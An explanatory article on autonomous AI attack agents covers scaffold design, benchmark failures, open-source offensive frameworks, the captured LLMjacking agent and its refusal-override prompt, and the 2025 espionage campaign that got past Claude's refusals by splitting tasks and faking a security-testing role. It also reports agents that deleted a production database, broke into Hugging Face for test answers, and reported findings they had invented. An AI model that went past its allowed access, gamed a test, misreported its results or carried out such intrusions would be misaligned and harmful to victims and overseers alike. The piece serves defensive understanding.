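# AI agents built to attack: autonomous adversaries in cyberspace and the defences against them

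## What counts as an AI agent built to attack?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. It takes an action (running a program, opening a web page, querying a database) and uses the result to choose its next action, until it reaches the goal or exhausts its budget, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, stores its memory and divides its work. Definitions vary, but most share this core idea. NIST, the US government's standards body, gives a shorter definition in its January 2026 notice *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which describes agent systems as capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments.

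An attack agent is an AI agent that someone has built or configured to attack computer systems without their owners' permission. In practice, most of the difficulty in applying this definition comes from deciding whether anyone intended the agent to attack and whether the owners agreed.

### An intrusion at a small company

A hypothetical dental-supply wholesaler has forty employees, a part-time IT contractor and a remote-access gateway that lets staff work from home. Security specialists divide an attack on such a company into stages, known together as the attack lifecycle. In the first stage, reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works for the company.

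The gateway runs software with a known flaw. Its manufacturer published a fix, or patch, two months ago, but the contractor has not installed it. A publicly known flaw that some systems have not patched is called an N-day. A flaw with no patch yet is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to deal with it. A zero-day costs an attacker far more, because they have to discover or buy it, whereas they can read about an N-day. In a study of how thieves might steal AI models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) lists the two as separate routes of attack and uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for one serious flaw in the Chrome browser.

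To get in, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. The exploit gives access only to the gateway, which holds no invoices or customer records, so the attacker looks there for passwords and other credentials to try elsewhere. The contractor used the same administrator password on the file server, so the attacker can log in to it. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and this attack needs only one such step. The attacker copies the customer records and the payroll out of the network, then encrypts the server and demands a ransom.

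The company has a security product that searches for signatures, the known traces of malicious software or traffic. A well-known hacking tool would have set off an alert. An attacker who logs in with a real password and uses the server's own administration programs leaves little for it to match.

These stages stay the same when an AI agent does the work. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, has an entry for a 2025 espionage campaign in which AI agents did much of the hacking. The entry lists reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, credential harvesting, lateral movement, data analysis and data theft, all of which human intruders also carry out.

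### What a model adds

Software has long broken into computers without a person directing it. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, began to spread on 2 November 1988 and within 24 hours had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those then on the internet. Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, spread through Windows machines to sabotage equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Its programmers had to write the sabotage code in advance for the particular equipment they expected it to find.

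Both programs spread without anyone approving each infection, but neither could go beyond the methods built into it. The Morris worm had a handful of ways into a machine and could try nothing else if they all failed. A worm with an exploit for the wholesaler's gateway would likewise fail once the contractor installed the patch. Adding a model lets self-spreading software choose a new method when the first one fails. If an agent's exploit returns an error, the model can interpret it, infer that the patch is there and switch to something else, such as an employee's password from an old leak or a forgotten test server.

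The same contrast holds among lawful security tools. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity AI* that an older web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known signature, whereas an agent can pick out promising parts of an application, write and run an exploit for them, and interpret the result. The drawback of this flexibility, according to Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, is that an agent's actions come from a probabilistic model, so its makers can neither fully predict them nor reliably explain them afterwards. A traditional tool gives much the same output each time it runs. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students penetration-testing methods, whereas writing an exploit used to mean writing code for one specific target. A patch makes that code useless but has much less effect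 on the method.

### Four things that go by the name of "AI attack"

Fixed malware is software whose authors wrote every step before release. Stuxnet belongs here, and so does ransomware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help last week, because no model takes part once the code is running. (Malware that calls on a model while it runs, to rewrite itself or pick its next command, lies somewhere between this and an agent.)

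Human attackers who ask AI for help are a separate case, and for several years they made up most of the public record. Happe and colleagues reviewed the misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. They found attackers using models mainly to gather information, write and debug malicious software, and write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up access. They rarely found novel attacks. The person still carries out the intrusion, though probably faster than without the model. The reports cover only what each company could see on its own services.

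An attack agent uses a model's output to act on the victim's systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored, which directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. Claude performed the intrusion operations, which Anthropic distinguished from older cases where models had mostly advised the people performing them.

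Some agents built for other purposes do harm by accident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call deleted everything and the outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. The damage resembled sabotage, but nobody had directed the agent against the company. NIST lists harm of this kind, with no adversary involved, as a separate risk.

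One case from July 2026 is hard to classify. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. OpenAI had set the models up to attack, with their usual refusals reduced, but only inside the test. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's (2026) *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The break-in was an accident by the standard of what OpenAI intended, but Hugging Face's defenders could judge only by what happened on their servers, and by that standard it was an attack.

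### Permission

In penetration testing, companies pay people to break into their systems to find the weak points before criminals do. This goes further than a vulnerability assessment, which normally runs automatically and only lists weaknesses, because the tester tries to exploit one. If the dental wholesaler hires a testing firm under a contract that names the machines in scope, and the firm's agent goes through the gateway and reaches the file server, that is a lawful test. If an employee of the firm points the same agent, with the same code, model and tools, at the wholesaler's competitor, it is an attack agent.

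Attackers have used security-testing tools in real campaigns. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform for AI-driven security testing, which anyone can download. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a suspected Russian-speaking attacker had used it in a campaign against FortiGate devices, which companies place at the edge of their networks to keep intruders out. The evidence came from the security company Team Cymru, which traced the platform's use through an internet address from which the attacker had scanned for vulnerable devices. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools, and according to Anthropic, they told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A model has no sure way to check such a claim, because any permission would be in a contract outside the computer.

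Requiring a human to approve each dangerous step doesn't help much either. Happe and colleagues call human approval a safety measure rather than a security measure. It lets a well-meaning operator catch an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a criminal from approving an attack on someone who never consented.

### Who decides what

Autonomy here means how much of an operation, and which decisions in it, a system handles without a human. Several researchers have adapted the numbered levels used for self-driving cars to measure it. Mayoral-Vilches defines six levels for hacking tools. At Level 0 a person works without any tools, which is rare. At Level 1 tools execute what the person decides, and at Level 2 a model suggests plans that the person carries out. A Level 3 system runs whole attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs a human for unexpected ones. A Level 4 system covers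 the full security assessment, including suggested fixes, with little human intervention. A Level 5 system needs no human under any conditions. In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches thought that no system had reached Level 5.

That verdict is now old, but the complaint behind it holds up better. XBOW, a company whose AI system had topped the leaderboard of a site that rewards people for reporting flaws, advertised a penetration tester that "requires no human input", but its security staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches works for a firm with a rival tool and so had a commercial reason to notice this, but XBOW itself admitted to the review.

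The same level number can also mean different things in different works. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive systems in the research literature at Level 3, which on its scale means that they work largely without human approval. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, a Level 3 system still depends on a person whenever something unexpected comes up. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define levels by the human's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. However, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and measure agents.

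Splitting an attack's autonomy into four decisions is more informative than simply calling the attack autonomous. The decisions are who chooses the target, the method and the moment of exploitation, and who decides what happens to the stolen data. In the campaign that Anthropic described, humans named the targets, and Claude worked out the methods, from mapping the networks to writing the exploits. Humans then approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and made the final decision on which data to take and keep. The Morris worm was also autonomous, but had nearly the reverse profile. Its author had fixed every method beforehand, and no human approved a target or a moment of exploitation.

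### The far end of the scale

An agent that made all four decisions well enough to beat a well-defended network would go beyond either example. Ee, Rosen and colleagues call such a system a HACCA in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They define it as an AI system that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns autonomously, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. It must be able to attack well-defended networks over weeks or longer while hiding its presence and keeping its access. It must also be able to sustain itself by setting up its own infrastructure, acquiring money and computing power, coordinating copies of itself and evading shutdown. The report considers such systems possible by the end of the decade, and examines them both as weapons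 and, if their operators lose control, as attackers in their own right.

Ee and colleagues measure "comparable to top criminal groups" on a RAND scale that sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC). The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attempt over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
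| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state, such as Iran or North Korea | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states, such as the US, China or Russia | 1,000 | $1 billion |

A HACCA has to reach at least OC3, the equivalent of ten experienced hackers working for several months. Ee and colleagues set the threshold there for two reasons. At OC3, attackers move from opportunistic attacks to campaigns that can seriously damage well-defended targets. They cite the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, as an example. OC3 is also the level at which operations become worthwhile for governments, either for espionage or for attacks on infrastructure.

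The scale is rough, as RAND acknowledges. Its levels are thresholds on a continuum, each level includes the abilities of those below it, and OC3 covers everyone from disgruntled employees to terrorists. The scale also measures attackers by headcount and budget, which suits human attackers better than software. An agent that matches the work of ten hackers may cost less than hiring them, so an OC3 rating indicates how strong an attack is but not how many people could afford to mount it.

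The break-in at the dental wholesaler would rank at OC1 or OC2. An agent that carried it out without human help would be an attack agent with a great deal of autonomy, but it would still be some way short of a HACCA.

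## How does an attack agent work?

An AI agent runs in a loop that resembles how expert human teams break into networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI attacks on simulated company networks, describes how these teams work. After each task, the team updates its record of what it knows and which machines it controls, then plans again. An attack agent's scaffold has to support planning, execution and record-keeping.

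### The parts of the loop

PentestGPT, an open-source penetration-testing system that researchers introduced in 2024, shows how the parts fit together. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomous version that PentestGPT's maintainers documented in July 2026. A planner, which is a call to an AI model, reads a summary of the run so far and picks one task, such as discovering machines, testing a possible flaw or exploiting it. An executor, which is a separate model call, receives that task with the few facts it depends on, runs the tools and returns the result. A controller, written in ordinary code without an AI model, sits between them. It checks that the plan is valid, limits the number of attempts and determines what enters the database that serves as the agent's memory. It accepts a finding only if the wording matches a stretch of real output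 from a command or tool. Every model call starts a fresh session, so only what the controller passes on carries over from one call to the next.

Other agents run several executors at once. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude acted as an orchestrator, breaking each attack into technical tasks for sub-agents that were also instances of Claude.

Suppose someone points such an agent at the wholesaler after the contractor has patched the gateway. The planner first sets a task to find which machines it can reach. An executor scans the company's addresses and reports two, the gateway and a web server left over from the trial of a new ordering system. The gateway's software has a well-known flaw, so the planner chooses to exploit it, but the exploit fails. The controller finds nothing in the output that proves access, so it records a failed attempt and the version number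 from the error message. The planner then drops the gateway and sets a task to examine the trial server. An executor gets into that server and finds a configuration file with a password in it. The planner proposes trying the password on the file server. The password works, and a last task confirms the access by reading back the account name.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a real attack agent that changed course in a similar way. The agent surveyed ten families of products, ranked their flaws and switched to the more valuable ones, but the campaign had little impact.

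According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), an explicit plan reduces invented actions because the model has to work from a recorded state of the attack. Memory keeps irrelevant tool output from filling the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Reliable connections to tools prevent failed commands, which cause about a fifth of failures in published experiments. Reviewing its own work lets the agent abandon a bad strategy without restarting the attack.

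### Where the loop breaks

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 failed runs by five systems, which two researchers sorted by cause of failure. The shares below come from that paper, and the examples apply its findings to the wholesaler.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% | The agent picks the right flaw but gets the command wrong |
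| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | The scan lists the trial server and the agent overlooks it |
| Lost findings | 18% | The password has dropped out of the context by the time the agent needs it |
| Premature commitment to one path | 16% | The agent keeps attacking the patched gateway |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% | The agent maps the network until its budget runs out |
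| Breakdown between stages | 12% | The agent gets into the trial server but never uses it to go further |

Engineers can fix missing tools, bad syntax and misread output fairly easily. When Deng and colleagues gave an older PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its completion rate on 104 web-hacking challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Failures of planning and record-keeping made up 58% of all failures and persisted even when the agent had the right tools and had used them successfully earlier in the run. They also grew more common as attacks got longer. Better tooling resolved 68% of the failures on the web challenges, which typically took one to three steps. On a simulated five-machine Windows network, where an attack had to chain five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained.

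Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to agents having no running estimate of difficulty. An agent can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or thirty, so it spends too much effort on bad paths and fills its context before it finishes a good one. Their system, PentestGPT v2, scores each path on its expected length, the strength of the evidence, the space left in the context and past success, and drops paths that score badly. It took over four of the five Windows machines, while earlier systems managed two at most. PentestGPT v2 also had better tools and a better memory, so the difficulty estimate doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, though, adding the estimate cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and didn't change the rate of tool failures.

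Agents also invent results. Lovelace and colleagues use the term "hallucinated finding" for cases where an agent asserts something that no output supports and then reasons from it. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) gives examples from tests of attack agents, where the proof of success is usually a flag, a secret string hidden on the target. Some agents worked out how to get the flag and declared the stage complete without getting it. On long tasks, agents lost track of which computer they were working on and searched for the flag on the attacking machine. In another case, the flag appeared in the middle of a long list of settings, and the model left it out of its summary. Agents also repeated finished stages and raised false alarms about flags they already held.

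The opposite error is "premature abandonment", which *MazeRunner* (2026) lists as its own class of failure. The agent identifies a viable route, then stops or switches away from it. Many systems also repeat actions that have already failed, according to *APT-Agent* (2026), which points out that an attack depends on exact identifiers and parameter names. An agent that gets a server's name slightly wrong will fail just as if it had not remembered the name at all.

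Lovelace and colleagues found that extra memory did not improve the performance of either of two versions of PentestGPT. In the older version, a person typed in the commands that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposed. The newer version ran autonomously with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave both a record of the parts of the target that the agent had already explored. This nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle in the older version, while in the newer one the planner never lost the findings that the record would have restored. The older version finished only one of the three practice machines, though it completed about half the subtasks on the other two. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agent had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a concrete plan of attack.

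PentestGPT's maintainers saw something similar on a harder target. The planner kept mapping the system and never chose to exploit anything, which they attributed to splitting the work too finely rather than to forgetting. Three practice machines with published solutions are weak evidence about attacks that last for weeks. Still, Lovelace and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both conclude, in different ways, that planning is the harder problem. *Staying on the Attack Path* gives more weight to unreliable memory and to fixed procedures that adapt poorly to the target. Some of this disagreement may come from the models, because a stronger model with a larger context window loses less information.

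### Incalmo

In 2025, when Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did the Incalmo research, a model on its own could rarely get through a network of dozens of machines. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. They modelled some on real breaches, such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax.

The researchers first gave models a command line and a prompt they had written with an expert. In the runs they analysed, between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to a successful attack, depending on the model and the network. Models also got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. One such mistake could end the attack, because an agent that fails to exploit the first machine cannot discover the machines behind it. The context also filled up, growing to about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments in which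 models process text) in one run of 108 commands. One of those commands added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Incalmo puts a layer between the model and the command line. The model can choose from five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs that people wrote in advance turn each action into working commands. Supporting services keep a structured record of the network, calculate possible attack paths and maintain control of captured machines.

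On the Equifax-like network, Claude Sonnet 4 requested a scan and infected one of the two web servers the scan found, but could get no further from there. It then infected the other server, found login details stored as plain text and used them to reach the databases. Incalmo copied the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

Incalmo with Sonnet 4 captured at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the same model with only a command line did so in 3. Both counts use a generous measure of success, which required capturing one asset in at least one of five attempts. Incalmo captured every critical asset in only nine networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. Anthropic reported a similar result from an early test on ten networks, in which five were fully compromised and four partly.

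Singer and colleagues then tested which parts of Incalmo mattered. When they replaced its five high-level actions with 19 lower-level ones, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. On nine of those networks, small models with the full system outperformed larger models that had only a command line. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out the five actions itself as well as plan the attack, it failed on all three networks tested. Incalmo therefore relied on the model for the plan and on human-written code for most of the technical skill.

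The simulated networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only known flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so an attacker would have to add others to threaten real networks. Incalmo failed on three networks because the models did not handle a step these required, a second scan from inside the network to find machines invisible from the internet.

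### What stronger models made unnecessary

Anthropic later compared two generations of its models on the Equifax simulation. With only standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched the attacker's own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only the standard tools. It identified the web software, recalled its well-known flaw, wrote a working exploit and used the web server to reach the databases.

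Sonnet 4.5 did this in two of five attempts, but without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of nine test networks. The flaw was also eight years old and widely documented. Security technologist Bruce Schneier still drew attention to the result in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), where he expected automatic exploitation to become a major change in cybersecurity.

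Models released since then have gone further. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to hacking challenges that human participants had struggled with even with AI assistance. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by itself when directed to.

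These results fit a pattern that Deng and colleagues found across five attack systems. The systems completed between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the choice of scaffold mattered less with the newer model. Much of the older engineering compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summaries compensated for small context windows, narrow sub-agent roles for difficulty following long instructions, and libraries of tool manuals for gaps in knowledge. Incalmo's translation of plans into commands also compensated for a weakness that at least the best models no longer have.

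Incalmo's gains were large with small models, and an attacker who has to use one, because it is free or runs on a single computer, would still benefit from a layer of ready-made actions. Even with a stronger model, an agent still needs to record what has happened and check it. The 2026 version of PentestGPT uses a frontier model but does both with ordinary code.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

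PentAGI, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and ARTEX are open-source frameworks that package these parts. Their stated purpose is penetration testing, but attackers have used all five in real intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google's analysts found that such tools can find and exploit simple flaws and adapt their tactics to the target's responses.

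*Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the security company Resecurity's analysis of PentAGI and similar agents. These agents combine a model, a lasting memory and specialised security tools. They automate much of a tester's job, from mapping the target and finding flaws to checking that an exploit works and writing the report. Resecurity thinks people remain essential for creative exploitation and for flaws in a company's business logic, such as an online shop accepting the same refund request twice.

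The frameworks differ in how much of the loop they supply. HexStrike AI mainly provides the means to act. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* explains that it is a server connecting a model to more than 150 security tools, and that Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, now includes it. The tools cover networks, websites and cloud systems, and the model can also use the server to write files and run its own programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese attacker who added the memory separately, by pairing HexStrike AI with Graphiti, a system that stores facts and when they were true. The agent used Graphiti's lasting record of the target to decide which tool to run next.

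ARTEX handles more of the process itself. The user enters a web address, and ARTEX plans the attack, explores the target and exploits what it finds. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, an article on a Japanese technology site, describes its design based on tests by the security company NebuSec. ARTEX divides the goal into tasks that three workers carry out in parallel. A shared database stores the machines, credentials and flaws they discover, and ARTEX uses it to plan the next tasks.

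ARTEX's workers share a database, but they don't always get information from each other in time. NebuSec set up decoy systems that contained booby-trapped files. In one case a worker recorded a warning about a dangerous file, but another worker still opened it because ARTEX has no way to pass warnings between workers as they arise. In other cases the trap gave NebuSec control of the environment ARTEX was running in, and ARTEX reported the compromise as a flaw in the target. This resembles the confusion between attacking machine and target in *Staying on the Attack Path*, and ARTEX was using recent models when it made the mistake.

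### The agent that Symantec captured

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent that stole the computing power it ran on. Penetration testers have no use for such an agent. The researchers were running a honeypot, a decoy that lures attackers so that defenders can study them, disguised as an AI model that someone had left open to the internet. The agent's operators took it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. Symantec published its analysis on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

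As in other attack agents, a model plans and conventional modules scan, exploit and steal. Unusually, this agent looks for AI models that other people have failed to protect and sends its reasoning work to them, a practice known as LLMjacking. The owner of the model pays for the computing, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid the account bans that an AI company could impose. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions defined about 74 tools, which covered scanning the internet for targets, exploiting common web software, copying databases, collecting credentials and controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agent could also install programs that use a victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. For commercial models, the operators had added text meant to override refusals,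 partly by presenting the theft of secrets as ordinary programming work.

In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. Some tools searched for more leaked keys and unprotected models. Symantec took these as signs that the agent was designed to sustain itself, since each break-in could provide the resources for the next.

The honeypot did not execute the agent's tools, so the agent's success against real targets is unknown. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent installed mining software and stole credentials, but also notes that Symantec gives no number of compromised victims. The captured prompt is good evidence of the operators' goals but much weaker evidence that they achieved them. A day after the prompt arrived, a second request came from a different address with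 a disguised script for installing mining software, apparently on servers that handle camera video, which the honeypot also captured without running. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests over the monitoring period, but most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files.

The 100,000 steps are also a limit that the operators set, and nobody has published a run of that length by this agent. In the Incalmo tests, 108 commands were enough to clutter a model's context. An agent would need far better record-keeping to use even a small fraction of the 100,000 steps. It would also have to work with whatever models it found, some of which would be weak and any of which could become unavailable once the owner noticed the bill.

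Symantec considers the individual techniques unremarkable. Its researchers were struck by their combination in one self-directed agent, which reduces the skill an operator needs: "an operator can hand the model a goal and let it work." Others had already moved in this direction. In March 2026, Zenity Labs saw someone send HexStrike AI's full set of tools to an exposed model. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *LLMjacking evolved* that attackers were building attack tools on stolen AI computing.

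### Malware that calls a model

Some malicious programs follow an overall sequence that the programmer fixed in advance and call a model over the internet for one part of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers two early examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, uses Google's Gemini model to disguise itself. In one version, the program prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite its entire source code, so as to evade security products that search for known signatures. Gemini does not choose whom the program attacks or what it does to them. The malware's author had switched off the self-updating function, and Google concluded that the unfinished program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. It did contain code to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders.

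PROMPTSTEAL had got further, since APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, had used it against Ukraine. Google said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it prompts an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. It runs these commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers. The model never receives the results, so it can't correct a failed command or follow up on an interesting file. A programmer could have written the same commands into the malware, but generating them each time means they can differ between machines.

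In PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET, the model does receive feedback from the device. Google's May 2026 analysis describes a module that sends Gemini a goal and a description of everything on the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe at a given position, and the malware performs it. ESET's initial findings covered one use, which was to keep the malware in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would stay active. But the goal is separate from the rest of the prompt, so Google infers that the developers meant the module to handle many kinds of task.

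PROMPTSPY is therefore closer to an agent than PROMPTFLUX or PROMPTSTEAL, although it acts on a single phone and doesn't plan a campaign across a network. It depends on access to Gemini, which Google can cut off, and its developers seem to have prepared for that by letting operators replace the access keys remotely. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play. Google's analysis describes what PROMPTSPY can do to a phone but mentions no victims.

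## What did the first reported AI-run espionage campaign show?

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025. Three months earlier, it had reported another series of break-ins that relied on Claude Code, and it compared the two to show how much had changed.

### The extortion case of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal the company tracks as GTG-2002. Using Claude Code, this person may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for vulnerabilities, extracted credentials during live intrusions and disguised hacking tools so that Microsoft's built-in security product would not recognise them. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting anything. Claude analysed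 the victims' finances to work out suitable ransoms and wrote the notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Security researchers call this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and let a model write it. Anthropic has given differing accounts of how much the human directed. In August it said Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic said that in the same case humans were still closely involved and directing operations.

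The two accounts can largely be reconciled. The August report says Claude gave real-time support and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests a criminal working alongside the agent and sometimes leaving a decision to it. If so, the later campaign differed mainly in how long the agent worked between instructions and how many targets it handled at once. Still, Anthropic stressed Claude's independence in August and the human's control in November, even though the November case was more autonomous.

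### Six phases

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

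The group had built a framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework gave tasks to instances of Claude, kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. It connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans did |
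|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup and choice of targets | Very little | Built the framework, chose the targets and convinced Claude that the work was legitimate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel and looked for weak points | Gave the initial direction and reviewed the results |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Researched flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they would work and reported back | Approved the move to active exploitation |
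| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tried them across the network and recorded what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| 6. Documentation and handover | Kept records of machines, credentials, methods and stolen data | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

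Anthropic gives two examples with timings. In the first, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it would work. A human reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then got in and began mapping the internal network. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the human's took two to ten minutes.

In the second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and sorted them by value. This took two to six hours, while human review took five to twenty minutes. According to the sequence Anthropic lists, Claude created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before a human looked at them, so the human approvals didn't cover every step that mattered to the victim.

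### How the group hid its purpose

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators posed as security testers and broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. For example, someone might ask one Claude session which services run on the dental wholesaler's machines, ask a second whether a certain login works, and ask a third to summarise a customer database. The wholesaler's IT contractor might make all three requests in an ordinary week. Claude would at least have to see the requests together to recognise a theft.

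The operators made that harder by spreading the pieces across many accounts. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous model capabilities, described the method under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025. According to the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), separate instances of Claude worked on parts of attacks against different targets, while a private network hid where the operators were connecting from. Within two weeks of the first offensive activity that the company could confirm, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the campaign and human investigators took over.

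Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked why it had taken so long, and suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise a flag at once. But defenders make the same request about their own networks every day.

The group used off-the-shelf tools and focused its own development on connecting them to Claude. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack technique. Anthropic concluded that such campaigns could spread quickly, because attackers can easily get the parts and need only coordinate them. The use of off-the-shelf tools also helps defenders somewhat, since many security products already recognise them.

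### Credentials that did not work

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Researchers have seen the same kind of hallucinated findings in PentestGPT and other attack agents, but here they misled the people running a real intelligence operation.

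A false credential wastes time, and repeated failed logins can alert the victim. The operators had to validate every result Claude reported, which reduced the benefit of automation. Klein described one of these checks in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Claude listed the assets it had found for a target and did not start testing them until a human had reviewed the list, so human approval also served as quality control. Anthropic called hallucination an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it didn't publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how large an obstacle it was.

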